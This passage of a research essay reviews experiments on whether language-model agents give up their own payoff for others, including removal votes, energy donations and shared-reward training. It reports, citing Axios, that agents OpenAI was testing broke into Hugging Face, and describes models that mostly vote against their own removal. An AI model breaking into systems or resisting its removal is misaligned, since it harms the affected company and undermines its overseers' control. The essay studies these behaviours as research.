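The bills in these games differed in many ways, so Rehm also wrote a single law and had the models vote on it outside the game. The voter was called Alex, and the law permanently removed either Alex or another agent, Blair. The lake had plenty of fish, just enough for five agents or too few. Rehm placed one of 11 notes before the rest of the prompt, or none, and collected 5,760 ballots:

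8 models × 2 reasoning modes × 3 lakes × 2 possible targets × 12 versions of the prompt × 5 repeats

Each ballot was a separate conversation with no game history, and the vote had no effect on any game. The table gives the share of yes votes for eight of the twelve versions, plus two that combine notes. The first two columns average over the three lakes.

| Note | Removing Blair | Removing Alex, the voter | Removing Alex under fatal scarcity |
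|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% | 34% |
| The rules permit removal | 49% | 17% | 41% |
| Too many agents will exhaust the lake | 56% | 21% | 48% |
| The removed agent leaves unharmed | 51% | 21% | 43% |
| The removed agent will not survive long | 40% | 8% | 23% |
| Removal requires a proven violation and a warning | 23% | 5% | 14% |
| Communal duty | 56% | 51% | 91% |
| Self-interest | 63% | 1% | 3% |
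| Communal duty, and the removed agent will not survive long | 50% | 32% | 74% |
| Self-interest, and the removed agent leaves unharmed | 62% | 13% | 31% |

The most striking result is the contrast between 91% and 2.5% (rounded to 3% in the table), both from 80 ballots on the voter's own removal under fatal scarcity. Rehm attributes the difference to a single sentence, but both notes are several sentences long.

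The communal note called accepting hard rules a virtue and said that sacrifice would "be rewarded at the end of the game through communal survival". The self-interest note told the voter to put its own survival first and be sceptical of laws that would remove it. Each note therefore came close to telling the model how to vote, and Rehm treats the communal note's effect as an upper bound on the effect of framing.

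Rehm concludes that there is almost no stable disposition to discover. If the models had a fixed willingness to sacrifice themselves, the same law on the same lake should have received similar support under both notes. The result rules out a willingness that holds regardless of instructions, but models may still have a default that they follow when nobody tells them what to value. Without a note, for example, Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 never voted for their own removal on any of the three lakes.

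Evidence for such defaults is thin, however, because Rehm used only one wording of each version. The 91% comes from 80 ballots, collected by giving the same text to eight models five times in each of two modes. In standard mode, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave the same vote in all five repeats of every version, so the repeats added almost no information about those two models.

The combined notes are more informative about self-cost because they show that the models took some account of what removal would mean for them, not only of the attitude Rehm had given them. Under fatal scarcity, self-interested voters' support for their own removal rose from 2.5% to 31% when Rehm told them that the removed agent would move to another profession, and communal voters' support for their own removal fell from 91% to 74% when Rehm told them that the removed agent would not survive long.

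The effect of scarcity is harder to interpret. Without a note, voters accepted their own removal in 4% of ballots when fish were plentiful, 8% when there were just enough and 34% under fatal scarcity. Under fatal scarcity, Alex's removal could save others, which it can't do when fish are plentiful, but Alex might also starve if all five agents stay, so it has less to lose by leaving. To separate concern for others from self-interest, a researcher could tell the voter that if the law fails, Blair will starve and Alex will survive.

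The communal note also nearly eliminated the difference between how often voters approved removing themselves and how often they approved removing someone else. Averaged over the three lakes, they approved removing Blair in 56% of ballots and Alex in 51%. This seems closer to counting every agent equally than to putting others first.

### Did the voters know they would be the ones to go?

A vote for a law that removes the voter is evidence of self-sacrifice only if the voter knows it is the target. Rehm tested this with a law from one of the games. Once the number of fish in the lake falls below a threshold, the law removes any agent that caught too little. Rehm varied the threshold so that removal would happen either immediately or only in a possible future crisis, and also varied whether the ballot named the agent.

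| When the removal happens | Agent named? | Yes votes when it removes another agent | Yes votes when it removes the voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Yes | 15% | 4% |
| Immediately | No | 16% | 14% |
| In a future crisis | Yes | 51% | 15% |
| In a future crisis | No | 56% | 54% |

The 54% in the bottom row probably overstates how often models volunteer to leave, because most of the models that supported the law seem not to have realised that it would apply to them. When Rehm named the voter as the future target, support fell to 15%, while naming another agent made much less difference. The models could have worked out that they were the target, because the ballot listed every agent's catch.

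Voters generally understood that the law could remove someone. In an earlier run of the same experiment, they mentioned the removal in two-thirds of their explanations for votes on the deferred law when the ballot summarised the law, and in 80% when it showed the full program.

Deferral also lowers the expected loss, because the crisis may never come. Across the live games, the agents passed 31 removal laws that named someone, and 28 of those were in runs that then removed an agent. Of the 66 deferred laws they passed, only 24 were in runs that later removed anyone. Even a voter that knew it was the target might reasonably expect to lose less under a deferred law.

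### Giving away energy

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made the loss take effect during the simulation. Five language-model agents each have a store of energy, which they use up by generating text. The energy cost of a response is:

0.015 × number of tokens × √(model size in billions of parameters)

A model of size 4 therefore uses about 60 energy for two thousand tokens, and a model of size 9 uses about 90. Each day, an agent can attempt a job, donate energy or do nothing. The jobs are exam questions that earn 200, 500 or 800 energy if answered correctly. An agent with no energy left is deactivated and can return only if another agent donates to it. Donors can give any amount, up to all of their energy.

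An agent that donates loses more than the energy it transfers, because donating also uses up the day's action. If it gives away 300 energy instead of attempting a job that would have earned it 150 on average, after subtracting the energy spent on text, its self-cost is 450 energy.

Hansen and colleagues compared two instructions. In the competitive version, they told each agent to "maximize your own energy". In the cooperative version, they told it to "maximize the TOTAL energy of ALL agents combined". Each version had five runs of 30 days.

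| Model | Donations as a share of actions, competitive | Donations as a share of actions, cooperative | Runs with a deactivation, competitive | Runs with a deactivation, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0% | 29% | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 0% | 3% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 9% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 13% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 0% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

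Nearly all the donations went to the two largest models, which kept running out of energy. When Hansen and colleagues stopped deducting extra energy from larger models, no agent ran out and none donated under either instruction. The donations were therefore mainly rescues. Gemma's 29% is a share of all its actions, including any on days when nobody needed rescuing, so it probably donated at a higher rate when another agent did need rescuing.

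The donations may not have served the goal set by the cooperative instruction, even if the instruction prompted them. A donation only moves energy between agents, so a rescue raises the group's total only if the rescued agent then earns more than enough to cover its own spending and the donor's lost day of work. In the competitive runs, which had no donations, Qwen3-8B earned about 55 energy for every 100 it spent and Qwen3.5-9B earned about 38, so reviving them probably reduced the total. The donors may have overestimated what the larger models would earn, or they may have been trying to keep the other agents active regardless of the effect on the total.

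Hansen and colleagues told the agents the deactivation rules, and each agent could see everyone's energy and its own last ten actions, so the donors had the information they needed to judge their risk. But the researchers did not check whether donors foresaw that they might run out of energy themselves, so the three deactivations among the smaller models may have been accidents. Donations may not have been the only cause. In the cooperative runs, Nemotron attempted more hard jobs and often failed them, which can leave any agent short of energy.

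A researcher could test whether a donor expects a donation to reduce its energy by asking it, in a separate copy of the conversation, how much energy it will have tomorrow with and without the donation. Rerunning the game from just before the donation would show whether the donation caused the deactivation. Even if it did, deactivation in this game is less severe than permanent removal because another agent can reverse it.

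Some of the donations might also have come from agents following others' suggestions. Each morning the agents recommended actions to one another, and some asked for donations to themselves. Without this discussion phase, donations fell from 29% to 13% of Gemma's cooperative actions, so Gemma still donated without being asked. Part of the drop is probably because agents generated less text without the discussion and so ran out less often.

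### Agents told to be generous

When a prompt tells an agent to value others, its generosity mostly shows that it follows the prompt. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied whether one cooperative agent could make its teammates more cooperative. They gave some models a prompt that included "You would rather be taken advantage of than take advantage of others", so those models were following instructions if they let themselves be exploited.

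The main game has two teams, each of which votes for Black or Red. Both earn 3 points if both pick Black and lose 3 if both pick Red. If they differ, the team that picked Red gains 6 and the team that picked Black loses 6. Whatever the other team does, a team that picks Black ends up with 3 points fewer than if it had picked Red, and the other team ends up with 9 more. Several versions seem to be a weaker test of costly help because the agents were also told to maximize the combined result of both teams. Picking Black raises that result by 6 points, so it is the correct choice under those instructions.

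The same researchers also used Sugarscape, a simulated world in which agents need both sugar and spice and can trade for whichever they lack. They told some agents to save themselves first, then help others survive, even by accepting bad deals from dying partners. They told others to accumulate as much as possible and gave a third group no values. Comparing these groups shows how much the instructions matter, but the first group's helpfulness doesn't show what the model would do without those instructions.

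Hsing and colleagues also created "seed agents" by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B to imitate cooperative arguments written by a larger model, Kimi-K2. They put 100 trained agents in one Sugarscape world and 100 untrained agents in another, and told all of them to exploit others. The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, and the untrained agents completed 21.6%. Because the trained agents kept cooperating despite an instruction to be selfish, their behaviour is better evidence about the model than the behaviour of an agent prompted to be altruistic.

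Completing trades still isn't evidence of self-sacrifice, because it benefited the agents that did it. In the trained population, 85% of agents avoided starvation, compared with 13% in the untrained one, and the trained agents had about three times as much wealth when they died.

Discussion can also change the choices a researcher is trying to measure. In the team game, adding one seed agent to four ordinary teammates raised the share of cooperative team choices from 25% to 62%. When the seed agent could announce its vote but not argue for it, the share was 38%. A vote cast after a discussion therefore partly measures how persuasive the other agents were. Recording each agent's choice before anyone speaks would provide a baseline.

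### Controls for prompts

The controls for simulated games, such as removing the recipient, also apply to language models. Prompted models need more controls, because they can respond to features of the text that don't affect the payoffs.

Paraphrases test whether a model makes the same choice when the wording changes. They should preserve the payoffs and the stated goal, which is hard to do. In Hsing and colleagues' initial comparison of models, GPT-5.2-Thinking's games reached the maximum combined score of 150 in an abstract version of the team game but only 24 in a version about an economic crisis in an election year. The payoffs had a similar structure, but the election briefing also warned that the other side expected to be exploited and added, "Don't disappoint them". The lower score may be a response to this encouragement to exploit rather than to the change of story.

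Labels such as "donate", "selfish" and "cooperate" can reveal which answer the researcher approves of. A neutral version would call the options J and K and state only what each party gains or loses. Neutral wording may also make a well-known experiment harder to recognise, especially if the payoffs are unusual. If a model gives half the money in a standard dictator game but nothing when the same choice has neutral labels, its first answer may have been a repetition of what people usually do in that game.

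The order of the options can matter as well. A model that always picks the first option will appear perfectly generous if helping is listed first and perfectly selfish if it is listed second. Averaging the two results gives 50%, which is easily mistaken for moderate altruism, so researchers should report both orders separately. For numerical answers, they can switch between asking how much the model gives and how much it keeps, much as Johnson and Obradovich switched between accepting and refusing tokens.

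Swapping the roles tests whether a model's choice depends on who bears the loss. Without a note, Rehm's voters accepted Blair's removal in 50% of ballots but their own in 15%, so their votes did not depend only on the law's effect on the group. In a dictator game, the researcher could also ask the model what the other player should do if they had the money. A model that recommends an even split in both roles may be applying a rule about fairness, whereas one that gives half but recommends that the other player keep everything favors the other player over itself.

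In a comprehension check, researchers ask the model who loses what under each option. Asking in a separate conversation avoids drawing the model's attention to the loss just before it chooses. The check should cover how likely the loss is, because a model voting on a law may understand the law without realising that it is itself the likely target. Researchers should report helping rates both for all answers and for answers from models that passed, because excluding the models that failed could leave mainly models that help.

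Finally, the stated consequences should happen in the simulation. If the model gives up 2 points, it should have 2 fewer to spend in the next round, and the recipient should be able to use the 5 points it receives. The researcher can then calculate the self-cost by restarting the simulation from the same moment, and can see whether the model still helps after losing points. The stated payoff then affects something the model can observe, although the loss is still not part of the model's training reward.

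Combining four paraphrases, two sets of labels, two orders and two roles gives 32 prompts. If the question is whether a model gives up its own payoff, the roles should be analysed separately, which leaves 16 prompts where helping reduces the model's payoff. A model might answer each of these 40 times, always helping on eight prompts and never on the other eight. Treating all 640 answers as independent gives a helping rate of 50%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 54%. Treating each prompt as one data point widens the interval to about 22% to 78%. The 50% average describes the model poorly in both cases, because its choice depends entirely on how the prompt is written.

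Suppose instead that the model helps in about 60% of answers to every prompt, hardly ever gives up the payoff when the recipient gains nothing, and passes the comprehension checks. These results would support the claim that, without instructions about what to value, the model tends to give up this stated payoff for this benefit to another. They would also be a reasonable basis for predicting its answer to a new wording of the same choice, but a larger sacrifice, a different recipient or an instruction to be selfish would each need a separate test. The stable rate could come from a model that gives weight to the recipient's gain or from one that has learned to answer as a generous person would.

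## Does shared-reward training make agents give up their own payoff elsewhere?

A model's willingness to give up a stated payoff may also depend on its earlier training. A shared reward makes some sacrifices worthwhile during training, and an agent might keep making them afterwards, when it is scored only on its own payoff.

### The reward-sacrifice hypothesis

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that when agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, some of them gave up or risked their own evaluation scores to help others. It also reports that at least one judged its own prospects to be near zero already. An agent that can no longer earn a score gives up nothing by helping, but training an agent on its own score should discourage it from giving up a score it could still earn.

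One possible explanation, posted online in September 2026, is that OpenAI had trained these agents in groups on the sum of their scores, and that they kept sacrificing their own scores even when the scores were no longer added together. This is a guess about OpenAI's training, based on circumstantial evidence.

Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving a hard problem alone, and each correct answer earns 1 point. Their expected total is 1 point. If one agent gives up on its own answer, tries different approaches and tells the others what it finds, each of the other four might have a 50% chance, raising the expected total to 2 points. The helper's own expected score falls by 0.2 points, but its training reward, which is the group total, rises by 1, so training favours the sacrifice. In a later evaluation where each agent keeps its own score, the same act still lowers the helper's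 expected score by 0.2 points, and the helper gets no share of the others' gains.

Testing this requires agents that each have their own score to lose. A helper that never submits its own answer has no score to sacrifice, so training agents to assist a coordinator would not be enough. How designers combine scores also matters. For example, Jha and colleagues' *s³* rewards a team for its best outcome, so its agents have no separate scores to sacrifice.

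The hypothesis is based on kin selection, which Hamilton's rule describes. Suppose an animal can die to save four relatives, each with a 50% chance of carrying the same gene for self-sacrifice. Its death saves two copies of the gene on average, while letting the relatives die saves only its own copy. In training, a tendency toward self-sacrifice in the network's weights takes the place of the gene. If teams in which one agent gives up its answer earn higher totals, the learning algorithm strengthens that tendency in every copy of the network.

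Shared network weights alone don't have the same effect as shared genes, since many of Jha and colleagues' individually rewarded copies stopped helping one another. The counterpart of relatedness in Hamilton's rule is how much the training reward counts a teammate's payoff.

### The instruction-following account

A possible alternative explanation is that the agents had learned to follow instructions they found in their environment. If a coordinating agent divides up a task and training rewards each helper according to the coordinator's result, a helper could do well by carrying out whatever the coordinator asks, without working out how its part serves the whole. It may then also comply when another agent asks it to give up its own score.

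This account is modeled on ants, which follow chemical trails left by other ants without needing to calculate whether each trip helps the queen reproduce. Some parasites exploit this by getting ants to work for them. An agent that follows instructions could similarly be exploited with a request that benefits nobody.

An agent that sacrifices its own score may have learned to value the group's total or to follow instructions. Either could happen in training that involved a group's results, so evidence of such training would not show which one the agent learned. The two explanations predict help in different situations. An agent that values the group's total should help without being asked when the benefit is large, and refuse when the benefit is small. An agent that follows instructions should help when another agent asks, even if the help is worthless, and rarely help otherwise.

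### How Avalon-M1 changed during training

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Avalon-M1*, where they trained a language model with 120 billion parameters to work as an organisation. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists. The organisation's reward is the total its members earn, and the learning algorithm applies the same advantage to every token they generate. Training ran for 200 steps on 147 environments, including software projects, research and trading.

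Zarov and colleagues then tested ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model), from step 50 to step 200, in scenarios the model had not trained on. They ran each checkpoint 30 times per scenario.

In the self-sacrifice scenario, eight agents are trapped with a limited supply of breathing gas. If two leave, which means almost certain death, the other six can survive until rescue arrives. The agents can draw lots, but none has to obey the result. In the public-goods game, a standard social dilemma, agents choose how much of their money to contribute to a common fund. One version lets agents punish each other.

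| Measure | Step 50 | In between | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary deaths per run | 0.73 | 0.03 to 0.30 from step 150 | 0.20 |
| Survivors per run, at most six | 5.23 | Peak of 5.60 at steps 186–190 | 5.10 |
| Agents picked by lot that left | 61% | Peak of 77% at step 170 | 68% |
| Contributions without punishment | 49% | 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 | 51% |
| Contributions with punishment | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |

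The fall in unnecessary deaths is the clearest change in the self-sacrifice scenario. Compliance with the lottery rose from 61% to 68%, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57).

The number of survivors rose until the last checkpoint, step 200, when the crew failed for the first time, in 2 of the 30 runs. In those two runs the crew drew lots, but most of the agents who were picked declined to leave. Nobody else volunteered, and the gas ran out with six or seven agents still aboard. One agent picked on the first day said it was happy to go if the group thought it should. It was still aboard on the seventh day, when it reasoned that leaving seemed to mean certain death, while staying left some chance of rescue.

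These two runs account for most of the fall in survivors. If everyone aboard died in both, the other 28 runs averaged about 5.5 survivors, close to the earlier peak. The two failures are also weak evidence that the final checkpoint was worse. None of the 270 earlier runs failed this way, but if two failures were distributed at random among all 300 runs, both would occur at the same checkpoint about 10% of the time.

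### Why fewer deaths need not mean more altruism

An unnecessary death is a sacrifice that saves nobody. When there are fewer of these deaths, the total number of sacrifices also falls, which would make the model seem less altruistic. Counting survivors instead would make it seem more altruistic for most of training. Neither count directly measures how willing the agents were to die for others.

Better coordination alone could explain the change. If each of the eight agents independently has a 25% chance of leaving, exactly two leave in about 31% of runs. In 37% fewer than two leave and the crew dies, and in 32% more than two leave, so some die unnecessarily. If the agents instead draw lots and always obey the result, each still has a 25% chance of leaving, but exactly two leave every time. This eliminates the failures and unnecessary deaths without changing the average number of sacrifices.

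Timing also matters. At steps 186–190, there were at most 0.30 unnecessary deaths per run, so if only two other agents had died, at least 5.7 would have survived. The actual average was 5.60, so there must have been other deaths. One possible reason is that a crew that delays uses more gas, so more agents have to leave. A crew could lose lives this way even if every agent was willing to leave but waited for another to go first.

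How much an agent gives up by leaving depends on the same expectations about the others. An agent that is sure others will leave in time gives up its life by going, but one that is sure nobody else will go and that one departure won't be enough expects to die either way. The rate at which agents leave in Zarov and colleagues' scenario therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of sacrifice.

The public-goods game is a better test of whether agents give up their own payoff to help others. Without punishment, contributions rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and ended about where they had been at step 50, which is not what we would expect if training had steadily increased the model's concern for others. Agents at every checkpoint began generously, but in 71% of runs from step 150, nobody contributed in the final round, compared with 23% at step 100. Contributions were high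 in the version with punishment, but agents may have contributed there just to avoid being punished.

In the stag hunt, each of eight agents chooses between hunting stag, which succeeds only if at least six join, and hunting hare, which guarantees 4 tokens. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56% over training. This decline in cooperation may not reflect a decline in altruism, because a successful stag hunt pays each hunter more than a hare does. If each of the other seven agents independently had a 56% chance of choosing stag, at least five would do so only 34% of the time. An agent might therefore choose hare because the hunt would probably fail. Its choice would deprive the others of a stag only when exactly five of them chose stag, which would happen 22% of the time.

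The agents' written reasoning fits this explanation. The share that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% at step 50 to 96–100% from step 150 onward. Explicitly self-interested language did not become more common.

In another game, agents in two teams could keep their tokens, spend them on their own team, spend them on a pool that benefited all eight agents, or use them against the other team. Spending against the other team fell from 56% of tokens at step 50 to about 2% at steps 150–165, then rose to 10–12%. The agents became less spiteful, but they did not redirect those tokens to the pool for all eight, which never received more than 1%. They kept 47–58% for themselves late in training, up from 20%.

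Zarov and colleagues found that the share of organisations in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% at the start of training towards 60% near the end. But during this training, a teammate's success raised the helper's own reward, so we can infer little from this rise about what agents do when scores are separate.

The measure also counts an organisation as helpful if even one specialist offers to help, and the time limit on each task rose from two hours to just over five. If 10% of two-hour runs contained an offer and offers continued at the same rate, about 23% of five-hour runs would contain one. Longer runs could therefore explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it. Because the measure counts offers and not any help that followed, it doesn't measure how much of their own work the specialists gave up.

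Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation became more conditional. Agents kept cooperating when cooperation was enforced or rewarded within an episode, but cooperated less when it depended on trust. Overall, the results don't support a uniform rise in altruism.

### The missing individual-reward arm

Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison group on individual reward, and they lacked the compute to train a single-agent version on the same tasks. One-fifth of their training runs used an agent working alone, but those runs updated the same model as the rest, so they don't provide a separate comparison. Even a model trained only on solo runs would be an imperfect control, because it would never have had a teammate to help or ignore.

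Without this comparison, a change between step 50 and step 200 could come from anything in training. For example, Zarov and colleagues used a learning objective that makes agents more averse to risk in environments where the goal was to build wealth. This might have contributed to the growing caution in the stag hunt. The tests also start at step 50, so they would miss any effect of the shared reward that was complete by then.

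Avalon-M1 can't distinguish between the two explanations of sacrifice either. Its specialists trained under a chief executive that assigned their roles, so training gave them an incentive to follow instructions as well as to raise the group's total. An agent that leaves when the lottery picks it may be following an instruction or trying to raise that total.

Training on individual reward can make agents less cooperative, so a study that compares it with shared reward also needs to run the same tests on the model before training. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning in social dilemmas made language-model agents opportunistic, even though they started with cooperative tendencies. Suppose a model helps in 50% of tests before training, 55% after training on shared reward and 10% after training on individual reward.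 The two trained versions differ by 45 percentage points, but only 5 of those points come from an increase under shared reward.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) is a partial precedent for building matched versions of one model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to behave as either a self-interested agent or a morally motivated one. They calculated the best choices for each type in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and trained the model to imitate them. Because they supplied the choices, the method can't show which habits an agent would learn from a shared reward.

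### Training the two groups

A decisive experiment would train two groups of copies of one model on the same tasks, for the same number of steps. Each agent's training reward would be the sum of the group's scores in the shared-reward arm and its own score in the individual-reward arm. Every agent would have to submit its own answer, and some tasks would have to give it a choice between working on that answer and helping teammates with theirs. Otherwise the agents trained on shared reward would have no opportunity to learn to give up some of their own score to help teammates.

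The prompts should be identical and should not describe how training combines the scores. Teammates in the individual-reward arm should also be unable to return favours.

Teammates with a shared reward have little reason to mislead one another in their messages, so agents in the shared-reward arm may learn that requests are worth following. They would then help more often in the final test even if they had not learned to value the group's total. To prevent this, researchers could script the requests used in training so that they have the same wording and the same chance of being useful to the agent's own task in both arms.

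Before the final test, the researchers should check that training had the intended effect. Agents trained on shared reward should give up their own answers in training tasks where this raises the total, and agents trained on individual reward should rarely do so. If the two groups behave alike in training and again in the final test, the researchers cannot tell whether sacrifice carries over.

### Testing with separate scores

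Both groups and the starting model would then play an unfamiliar game in which each agent keeps its own score. The prompt should make this explicit, and a separate comprehension check should confirm that the agents understand it. The helper should also clearly be able to earn its own points, so that it can't treat them as already lost.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, provides a useful model for the test. An agent can answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or pay a cost k to discover a hidden danger that threatens another agent's decision. In one version, scripted partners ensure that the team succeeds if the agent looks for the danger and fails if it doesn't. If α is the agent's share of the value of the team's success, its gain from helping is:

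α − 0.35 − k

With α = 0.3 and k = 0.1, an agent that helps loses 0.15, while its partner gains at least 0.7. Malenfant varied the share and the cost separately and tested several released models. Among Anthropic's models, Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, and Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, although both correctly identified the higher-payoff option every time they were asked. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when it would lose 0.05 by helping.

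These results show that some models help despite a stated loss that they understand, but they don't show why, because the models differ in far more than how their developers combined rewards. The setup also matters. In a version of the game without scripted partners, Fable 5 looked for the danger in only 5.6% of cases when the loss was 0.15.

Changing α also changes both agents' shares, because a smaller share for the helper means a larger one for its partner. This may be why Opus 4.8 helped in only 14.8% of decisions where it would lose 0.05, well below its average across all decisions where helping meant a loss. It must have helped more often at some larger losses, some of which may have offered its partner more.

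A transfer test should therefore vary the agent's loss from helping and the group's gain independently. The agent could lose 2, 4 or 6 points by helping, and the rest of the group could gain a total of 0 or 5. The agent would also receive a scripted message containing a request to help, a request to keep working on its own task, or no request. The researchers would present the 18 combinations (3 × 2 × 3) in random order and with several different wordings.

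The two hypotheses predict different results:

| Choice in the test | Reward sacrifice: trained on shared reward | Reward sacrifice: trained on individual reward | Instruction following: both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 2, group gains 5, no request | Usually helps | Rarely helps | Rarely helps |
| Lose 6, group gains 5, no request | Rarely helps | Rarely helps | Rarely helps |
| Lose 2, group gains 0, asked to help | Rarely helps | Rarely helps | Usually helps |
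| Lose 2, group gains 5, asked not to help | Usually helps | Rarely helps | Rarely helps |

With a cost of 6 points included, the reward-sacrifice hypothesis gives a more exact prediction. An agent that still acts as if it were rewarded for everyone's combined score should give up 4 points when the rest of the group gains 5, since this raises the total by 1, but should not give up 6, since this lowers the total by 1. An agent that gives up points in both cases may have learned a general habit of helping without learning to compare costs and benefits.

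The two tendencies may also occur together. For example, agents trained on shared reward might help unasked in 60% of cases where the group gains 5, and comply with 40% of requests for useless help. If the rates for agents trained on individual reward were 10% and 40%, shared reward would explain the difference in unrequested help, while something common to both groups would explain their compliance with useless requests.

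Each training run should count as one observation. If helping rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, ten runs per arm would reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more. Zarov and colleagues could not afford even one matched run for a model of Avalon-M1's size, so an experiment with twenty runs would probably have to use a much smaller model. A clear result would be evidence that training with shared reward can lead agents to give up their own payoff when scores are no longer shared, although a larger model might be better at noticing the change.
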